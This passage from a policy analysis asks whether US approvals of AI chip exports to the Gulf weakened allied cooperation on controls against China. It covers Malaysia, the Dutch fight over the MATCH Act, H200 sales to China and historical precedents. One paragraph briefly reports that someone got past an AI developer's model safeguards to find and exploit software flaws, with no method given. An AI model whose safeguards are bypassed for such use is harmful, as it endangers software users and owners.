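The officials quoted above didn't link the November 2026 complaints to the Gulf, although the complaints could be about it. Anwar mentioned only one Gulf country, Saudi Arabia, and only to say that a Saudi oil investor might want its Malaysian crude sent home for processing. Brazilian and Thai companies compare themselves with their competitors, Microsoft and Google, rather than with G42.

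This is moderately good evidence that the Gulf approvals are not the main grievance, but governments don't always say what they think. Malaysia and Singapore are negotiating with Washington and want Gulf investment, so they have reasons not to attack the UAE in public. Officials may make the comparison with the UAE in private, where it would be most useful as a bargaining argument.

The complaint about unpredictability is indirectly connected to the Gulf approvals. BIS went eighteen months without replacing the diffusion rule, and during that time the Gulf states got their own terms. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reports a call for better guidance and support for Malaysian companies facing the new licensing requirements. Such a company might well notice that Abu Dhabi had negotiated its terms in advance, while Malaysia was asking about its own afterwards.

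### Are governments acting as if the terms are negotiable?

Many countries are offering purchases and security measures in return for chip access, but it is hard to attribute this to the Gulf deals. The EU is the clearest example. In a joint statement with the United States in August 2025, it said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and planned to adopt US security requirements to prevent leaks. The United States said it would "endeavor to facilitate" the exports. BIS was not enforcing a license requirement against ordinary EU buyers at the time, so the EU was making these offers largely to protect access it already had.

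A government that trusted the rules would have no reason to do that, but the statement came out of tariff talks. So did Malaysia's October 2025 trade agreement, which commits Malaysia to cooperate on export controls and keep its companies from undermining American controls. India's February 2026 framework with the United States also mentions more trade in AI processors and cooperation on export controls. Governments had to offer Trump something in 2025 and 2026 whether or not he sold chips to Abu Dhabi. Japan and South Korea, which had top-tier access to chips even under the diffusion rule, pledged hundreds of billions of dollars in investment to get lower tariffs. Saudi Arabia's pledge fits the critics' theory better, given the timing of Humain's license, but it began as a broader offer in January 2025, before there was a Gulf chip deal to copy.

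Malaysia's permit rule suggests that threats were working too. It came ten days after Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was drafting restrictions on chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand. Malaysia appears to have tightened its controls because it expected to lose access, which is how a credible control is supposed to work, although BIS restricted Malaysia anyway sixteen months later.

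That sequence may do more to discourage cooperation than anything the UAE received. In the earlier model, it lowers r, the chance that a compliant government will get chips. BIS could answer that Malaysia complied poorly, since the country's trade minister admits he doesn't know who imports the chips. But without a published standard, Malaysia can't tell whether it failed or could never have passed.

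Singapore's experience supports the same conclusion. It was among the first governments to join the Pax Silica initiative, in December 2025, a month before the UAE. The UAE now has A:5 status, while Singapore has a new license requirement.

Evidence of a turn to Chinese suppliers is weaker. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project using 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend AI chips, then withdrew the remarks almost immediately. Trade statistics don't separate AI chips from other processors, so a gradual shift would be hard to see, and three weeks is too short for the November rule to have changed anyone's purchasing. Anwar told parliament that Malaysia had no other choice if it wanted to advance its semiconductor industry, which suggests he had no Chinese alternative ready.

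His handling of the November rule is probably the best evidence for the critics, because he treated a published regulation as an opening offer. Within two weeks of its taking effect, he described the American terms as the current state of a negotiation and stated the limit of what Malaysia would accept. The UAE's success may have encouraged him, but so may a year of tariff bargaining with the same administration.

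### Different risks, different treatment

Washington responds that the five countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", a phrase from the rule that Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*. This is well supported for Malaysia and Singapore, since American prosecutors have described smuggling routes through both and both governments are themselves investigating possible re-exports. Indonesia hosted chips meant for a Shanghai company. There is less public evidence against Thailand, and even less against Brazil.

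The UAE has no comparable public record of AI chip smuggling, which supports the American argument, but until recently the country had far fewer chips to smuggle.

The ranking would be easier to judge if it had a stated criterion. The closest thing to one in the regulations is membership in the four international export control regimes, which the country tables record. Brazil belongs to two of them, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, while the UAE and Singapore belong to none. If regime membership determined the ranking, Brazil would rank above the UAE.

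BIS gave other reasons for the UAE's upgrade, including defense ties, trade, investment and a working export control system. Singapore does well on most of these. It has had a free trade agreement with the United States since 2004, hosts American warships, and passed its own strategic goods law in 2002. It also belongs to A:6, the partner list that exempts Israel from the license requirement. The clearest differences between the two countries are the UAE's part in the war with Iran and Singapore's part in the Megaspeed affair. Those may be good grounds for treating them differently, but only the Megaspeed affair concerns diversion.

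BIS may also have intelligence on Brazil or Thailand that it can't publish, and a detailed scoring system would show smugglers where to go next. Neither problem would stop BIS from telling a government what it must do to get off the list. The rule is open for comment, so BIS could still add a way off the list.

The administration has also undercut its own argument about risk. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. According to Tang, Trump then suggested that Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. If that is right, Washington let diplomacy with Beijing affect its handling of the company that made Southeast Asia look risky. Officials in Singapore, who were helping to investigate Megaspeed in June 2025, have reason to resent that.

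## Are allies coordinating less, and are the Gulf deals the reason?

Singapore and Malaysia mostly buy AI chips or house them for others. The controls on China depend more on the governments whose companies make the chips and the chipmaking machines. If the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan stopped cooperating, Chinese factories could buy much of what American companies are barred from selling them. None of the four appears to have loosened an existing control since May 2025. The Netherlands opposes a US demand for tighter controls, but that dispute began before the Gulf deals.

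### What the four governments control

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on chips. Its older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines can still produce fairly advanced chips, though more slowly and with more waste. Japanese companies are the leading makers of the machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive chemicals and of many of those chemicals. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside an AI processor, and TSMC in Taiwan makes the processors.

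American companies dominate some other chipmaking steps, but they often have a close Japanese rival. If the US stops an American firm from selling an etching machine to a Chinese factory and Japan lets a Japanese firm sell one, the American firm loses the sale with very little effect on China. The foreign direct product rule lets BIS claim jurisdiction over many foreign-made tools, but enforcing it against a friendly government's largest companies is slow and unpleasant, so the US has usually tried persuasion first.

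An ally could coordinate less by refusing to match a new US rule, by granting licenses that it used to refuse, or by delaying a ban on servicing. Lithography machines need regular parts and repairs, so a servicing ban would hurt the factories China already has. Looser licensing would be the clearest sign of weaker coordination. Refusing new restrictions is harder to interpret, because the ally may never have been willing to go that far.

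| | Main contribution | Controls on China by May 2025 | Public conduct since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Lithography machines | No EUV exports; licenses for some DUV machines since 2023 | No known loosening; joined Pax Silica; opposes the MATCH Act |
| Japan | Coating and cleaning machines, chemicals | Licenses for 23 types of chipmaking equipment since 2023 | No known loosening; early member of Pax Silica |
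| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | Relied mostly on US rules | Early member of Pax Silica; its companies accepted yearly US licenses for their factories in China |
| Taiwan | Advanced processors | TSMC followed US rules on Huawei | Put Huawei and SMIC on its own export blacklist in June 2025 |

### The Dutch fight over the MATCH Act

The open dispute is over the MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in April 2026. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that allied governments would have 150 days to limit their own companies' sales and repairs of advanced chipmaking machines in China as tightly as the United States does. For any ally that missed the deadline, the Commerce Department would lose its current discretion and have to apply US controls to that country's equipment. BIS now offers allies an exemption as an incentive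 to adopt equivalent controls, and the bill would replace that incentive with the deadline.

Dutch ministers went to Washington twice within a short period to argue against proposed US restrictions on ASML's exports, and the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, seemed mainly irritated after the second round of talks (NL Times, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*, 2026). In November the foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". Sjoerdsma then told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the US bill could leave ASML unable to do business in China at all (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026).

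Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten joined the protests in December, when he stood beside President Emmanuel Macron in Paris and called the MATCH Act's chip restrictions "extremely unwise" (The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten calls US MATCH Act chip restrictions 'extremely unwise'* (2026)). The Dutch parliament warned American lawmakers in a letter that they risked undermining the technological advantage they wanted to protect (The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026)). Two days later Jetten announced a direct appeal to Congress (The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026)). The bill's American supporters want to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress expects to take up this month.

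China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025 and should provide about a fifth in 2026, or roughly €2.3 billion a quarter based on third-quarter sales of €11.7 billion. Demand for AI chips elsewhere has made the company less dependent on China, yet Dutch objections have grown stronger. This is partly because the bill would require more than earlier US requests did, but the Dutch government also seems to object to Washington writing its export rules.

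None of the Dutch statements quoted here mentions the Gulf. The officials talk about sovereignty, lost business and the risk of a backlash in China. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, also warned of a backlash, saying that limits on sales would push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster. The Dutch government had good reason to use its best arguments against the American bill in public, so it seems not to have considered the Gulf deals one of them. An official may well have raised the UAE in a private meeting or a committee room.

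The timing also suggests that the Gulf deals are not the reason. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*, notes that ASML's most advanced machines have been off limits to China since 2019. The Netherlands added limits on some DUV machines in 2023, and by 2024 the Biden administration was pressing it to restrict servicing too. The Dutch were therefore resisting limits on servicing a year before President Trump went to Abu Dhabi.

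The distrust is mutual. In June 2026 the United States accused ASML of letting one of its most advanced machines reach China. ASML denied it, and nobody has published evidence for the claim. Reports in November about Nvidia's Jensen Huang and a businesswoman whom US officials suspect of spying for China then increased support in Congress for the MATCH Act, which would restrict ASML.

### Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

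Taiwan has moved closest to the American position. In June 2025, a month after the Gulf deals, its trade authorities added Huawei and SMIC to a list of organizations that Taiwanese companies need a license to supply. This suggests that Taiwan had not lost faith in US controls, but it depends on the United States for its defense, so it would probably cooperate on chips even if it thought the Gulf deals were a serious mistake.

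South Korea never had many export controls of its own to loosen. Its memory makers mostly follow the US rules that apply to them, and they have large factories in China that need American tools. BIS revoked the companies' standing permission to import those tools, then gave Samsung and SK Hynix annual licenses for 2026. The factories kept running, but the companies now have to apply every year. If South Korea's government feels less sure of Washington than it did, this licensing change is a more obvious reason than the approval of chip exports to G42.

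Japan is under pressure from China. Relations worsened in November 2025 after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that Japan's military could intervene if China attacked Taiwan. China has since imposed export controls on Japanese firms. In September 2026 it began requiring importers of Japanese dichlorosilane, a chemical used to make chips, to leave cash deposits with Chinese customs of up to 99.2 percent of the import's value (Chan and Yamaguchi, *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports*, 2026).

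China says it is responding to unfairly cheap exports, and an investigation continues. Whatever China's motive, Japan now has a clear idea of how much a dispute with Beijing can hurt it. If Tokyo hesitates over the next American request, fear of retaliation would explain it at least as well as doubts about American resolve.

### What Pax Silica asks of its members

The best evidence that allies are still willing to work with Washington is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to reduce reliance on China in supply chains for chips and AI. Taiwan took part in the launch as a guest. Japan, South Korea, Britain and Australia had already joined when the Netherlands signed on June 23, 2026. The European Union, Germany and Greece joined in the same expansion, according to Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026). IANS's *AI security* (2026)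 reports that Pax Silica had 24 members in late June and that 35 countries endorsed a separate statement on AI.

These governments joined after the Gulf deals of 2025. The UAE was already a member when the Europeans signed, and its membership evidently didn't deter them. The June signatures came before the July 2026 upgrade, so they aren't evidence of how allies reacted to that decision.

Membership in the US-led Pax Silica initiative requires little. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who runs the initiative, describes it as "very flexible". The projects he listed were a $50 million logistics platform for Panama, a manufacturing curriculum developed with Stanford University, and an economic security zone in the Philippines. The United States and nine partners have also signed a San Francisco Declaration on securing the AI supply chain, alongside a proposed $250 million fund whose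 financing is unclear (Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026)). India is one of the signers (Free Press Journal's *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative, Signs San Francisco Declaration* (2026)). The fund would equal about a tenth of what ASML earns from China in a quarter.

None of these projects requires a member to match an American export control. The Netherlands signed during the trip on which Sjoerdsma lobbied against the MATCH Act, and Gore-Langton reports that the cabinet hoped that looking like a reliable partner would persuade Congress that the existing restrictions were enough. Joining was partly a way to resist tighter controls. Pax Silica is therefore evidence that allies are not abandoning the United States, but it is poor evidence that they will give up sales when Washington asks.

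### American chips for China

Allied governments restrict their own companies on the understanding that American companies won't take the business. Washington has weakened that understanding far more by approving sales to China than by approving sales to the Gulf.

The reversals began with the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for China to stay under the October 2023 threshold. In April 2025 the administration required a license for it, which halted sales. In July it told Nvidia that it would grant the licenses, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales to China. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip. By December Trump was willing to allow sales to China of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's TPP.

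The January 2026 rule implementing Trump's decision allowed case-by-case review for chips with total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900 TPP, narrowly qualifies. The Bureau of Industry and Security limited the new policy to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau, so Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere still faced a presumption of denial.

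For most of the year outsiders didn't know how many chips BIS had approved. On November 19 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing records that the government normally keeps confidential. They show approvals for 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips, according to Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* (2026). Companies had applied to sell 3.4 million, so BIS had approved about a quarter.

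The approved buyers include some of the companies that most worry American officials. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists approvals for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to buy 75,000 Nvidia chips each, and for subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent to buy 75,000 AMD chips each. The Pentagon has designated Alibaba and Tencent as Chinese military companies.

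The chips for China are weaker than the ones BIS licensed for G42 and Humain, so comparing the number of chips exaggerates the difference. Each chip for China has a TPP of about 15,800 if all of them are H200s, or just under 21,000 if all are as powerful as the rule allows. The Gulf licenses covered 70,000 GB300 equivalents, each with a TPP of at least 40,000, or twice that if Commerce was counting two-processor modules.

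| | Chips or modules | TPP each | Total TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, if all are H200s | 879,868 | 15,800 | 13.9 billion |
| China, if all are at the rule's ceiling | 879,868 | 21,000 | 18.5 billion |
| Gulf, counting single processors | 70,000 | 40,000 | 2.8 billion |
| Gulf, counting two-processor modules | 70,000 | 80,000 | 5.6 billion |

The approvals for China come to between 2.5 and 6.6 times the Gulf licenses. They could be lower if many of the chips are weaker models, which the rule also allows. Still, if ByteDance's AMD chips are MI325Xs, its approvals work out as:

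75,000 × 15,800 + 75,000 × 20,900 ≈ 2.75 billion TPP

BIS approved about as much computing power for this one Chinese company as for G42 and Humain combined, if we take the lower count for the Gulf.

Approved chips are not necessarily delivered. The BIS tables, dated May 11, 2026, mark the transactions "Approved, not shipped", and Nvidia has reportedly stopped sending H200s to China despite having some licenses. The Gulf figure will also become outdated because G42 no longer needs licenses. A full gigawatt of Stargate UAE, with about 320,000 GB300s, would have a TPP of 12.8 billion, close to the lower estimate for China. In a few years, the Gulf may well have received more American computing power than China got under these approvals.

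For an ally, though, the destination matters more than the amount. A Dutch minister who has to tell ASML to stop repairing machines in China will find it hard to explain why Nvidia and AMD may sell processors there. Defenders of the H200 decision reply that selling China chips keeps it dependent on American suppliers, while selling or servicing chipmaking tools helps it make its own. The two policies can be consistent on that view, but they still let American companies sell to China while a Dutch company gives up business there.

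More chips for the Gulf mean more orders for companies in allied countries. TSMC makes the GB300, Korean companies supply much of its memory, and ASML sells machines to both. Allied governments therefore have a good commercial reason not to complain about the approvals. No Dutch, Japanese, Korean or Taiwanese company gave up business in Abu Dhabi to make the controls work.

### The affiliates rule and Nexperia

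Under the 2025 trade truce with Beijing, BIS suspended its affiliates rule after six weeks. The rule had extended the blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed ones. It added listed companies' stakes together, so a company was covered if two blacklisted firms each owned 25 percent of it (Federal Register, 2025).

The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, but BIS extended it to January 10, 2027, in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). China announced the same day that it would suspend its own export controls on 16 American organizations for another two months, in line with the latest round of trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) also links the American extension to the truce. The extensions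 were both for two months, and the two governments were plainly exchanging the suspension of one control for the suspension of another.

The affiliates rule mattered particularly to the Netherlands because of Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, was on the blacklist, so the rule would have cut Nexperia off from American goods too. In June 2025, American officials had warned the Dutch government that Nexperia's Chinese chief executive would probably have to leave if the company wanted an exemption. On September 30, as the rule came out, the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia's decisions. It cited poor management and denied acting under American pressure.

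China responded by blocking exports of Nexperia's chips, and carmakers around the world faced shortages within weeks. Washington then suspended the affiliates rule as part of its deal with Beijing, and the Dutch suspended their own order about a week later. Even if the Dutch had acted entirely for their own reasons, they ended up in a damaging dispute with China while the United States traded away the rule that had made the matter urgent. This episode is much closer to the loss of trust critics predict than anything that happened in the Gulf, and it involves the government whose cooperation on chipmaking tools matters most.

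### Tariffs and the order on Anthropic's models

Allies have also had reasons to distrust the United States that have little to do with export controls. In 2025 Washington raised tariffs on all four of these economies, then lowered them in return for investment and other concessions. In January 2026 Trump threatened additional tariffs on eight European countries, including the Netherlands, because they opposed his plans for Greenland, and dropped the threat within days. Governments that have just been through these disputes will be warier of any new American demand, regardless of which chip exports BIS approves for the Gulf.

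Then the United States used an export control that directly affected allies. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent the AI company Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could use its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. Reports suggested that someone had found a way past the safeguards and could use the models to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality quickly enough, so it turned both models off for everyone.

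*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that a second letter on June 26 exempted some trusted partners from the restrictions on the more specialized model, and that international access to the more widely used one returned on July 1 with tighter safeguards. Businesses and government offices in allied countries had lost tools they were using, without warning and usually without any contractual remedy. The department had published no criteria for the decision and at first made no exception for allies. Macron said publicly that European governments couldn't build on models that might disappear overnight.

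In the compliance model, the order lowered r for everyone, since even the most cooperative ally lost access. Woodward and Rogoyski compare it to satellite navigation. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000, but it could still deny the service in a crisis, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. Allies that doubt an American assurance can spend money to become less dependent on the United States without breaking with it.

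The order didn't stop these allies from cooperating with the US elsewhere. The Netherlands and the European Commission joined Pax Silica on June 23, while Anthropic's models were still unavailable to them. But the Dutch government was also reducing its dependence on American companies. In late May it had blocked an American takeover of Solvinity, the company that runs the country's login system for public services, because it feared the data could become subject to US law.

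### CoCom and the drone rules

The United States has made exceptions to shared controls before, and two cases are useful because enough time has passed to see the consequences.

During the Cold War, Western governments used a body called CoCom to agree which technologies to keep from the Soviet bloc. A member that wanted to sell a restricted item had to ask the others for an exception. The United States was the strictest member in the 1950s and 1960s, but during the détente of the 1970s it became the heaviest user of exceptions. The political scientist Michael Mastanduno argued in *Economic Containment* (1992) that this helped weaken CoCom, because allies concluded that the United States was bending the rules for its own exporters and saw less reason to hold back theirs.

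The damage didn't last. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States stopped seeking exceptions for sales to the Soviets and got the allies to do the same. CoCom became stricter during the 1980s, although companies in Japan and Norway still secretly sold them equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. The members dissolved CoCom in 1994 because the Cold War was over.

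The worst quarrel of the period was over American pressure rather than leniency. In June 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment that used American technology. Britain, France, Italy and West Germany backed their companies, and Reagan lifted the sanctions after five months. The Dutch complaint about extraterritorial rules is almost identical to the European objection in 1982.

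CoCom's exceptions let American companies sell to the adversary while other members held back, so they resemble the H200 approvals much more than the Gulf ones. If the precedent holds, allies will mind the H200 policy, and Washington could repair much of the harm by ending it.

The drone case is a closer parallel to the Gulf deals. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime had agreed to a strong presumption of denial for exports of large drones. On July 24, 2020, the first Trump administration announced that it would no longer apply that presumption to drones flying slower than 800 kilometers per hour. Shephard Media's *Allies remonstrated with US on new UAV export policy* reports that close allies had explicitly asked the administration not to make the change, and quotes Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, on the "great and widespread opposition" among them.

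Less than four months later, the administration proposed selling the UAE up to 18 armed drones. The sale stalled in 2021 when the UAE suspended talks over American conditions, amid US concern about the UAE's use of Huawei equipment. The Biden administration kept the new reading of the rules, and the second Trump administration loosened it further in September 2025. The regime has survived, but its limit on large drones now restricts American exporters much less.

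The allies still cooperated on chips after Washington ignored their objections to drone exports, for which the UAE was one of the first intended customers. Two and a half years later, in January 2023, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict exports of chipmaking tools to China. A change of president had helped, and the officials who handle missile exports aren't always those who handle chips. Even so, the unpopular exception for a Gulf buyer mainly damaged the missile-export agreement it broke.

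Allies could likewise treat the Gulf deals as permission to sell chips more freely to the Gulf themselves, while judging requests about China separately.

### How much of the distrust belongs to the Gulf?

It is hard to name a decision by any of the four governments that would have been different if the United States had never licensed a chip for G42 or Humain. The Netherlands would still oppose the MATCH Act, because the bill would override Dutch law and take away ASML's Chinese business. Japan would still be worried about Chinese retaliation. South Korean companies would still have lost their standing permission, Nexperia would have run short of American support, and European offices would have lost access to Anthropic's models.

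If Washington had kept blocking sales of H200-class chips to China, the dispute over servicing would remain, but American officials could tell The Hague that both countries' companies were giving something up. That would probably help the United States more than taking back every chip it has approved for the Gulf.

The Gulf deals could still matter as part of a pattern. An official in Tokyo may consider the UAE, the H200 and the affiliates rule together and conclude that American controls are negotiable. If so, dividing the blame between them is partly artificial. But the Gulf deals would be the mildest part of the pattern, because the United States at least demanded security terms in 2025 and the chips weren't going to the country it had asked allies to restrict.

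On the public evidence, the Gulf deals account for a small share of whatever trust these four governments have lost. Sales to China, tariffs, and controls that affect allies directly are more likely causes.

The July 2026 upgrade of the UAE's status is the most likely to change that. It put the UAE in the same formal group as Japan and the Netherlands, though the UAE belongs to none of the control regimes those two countries have supported for decades. The upgrade came nine days after European users got Fable back. Any effect on allied rules would take time to appear. The Dutch took seven months to turn their January 2023 agreement with Washington into a license requirement, and the UAE has had its new status for less than five.
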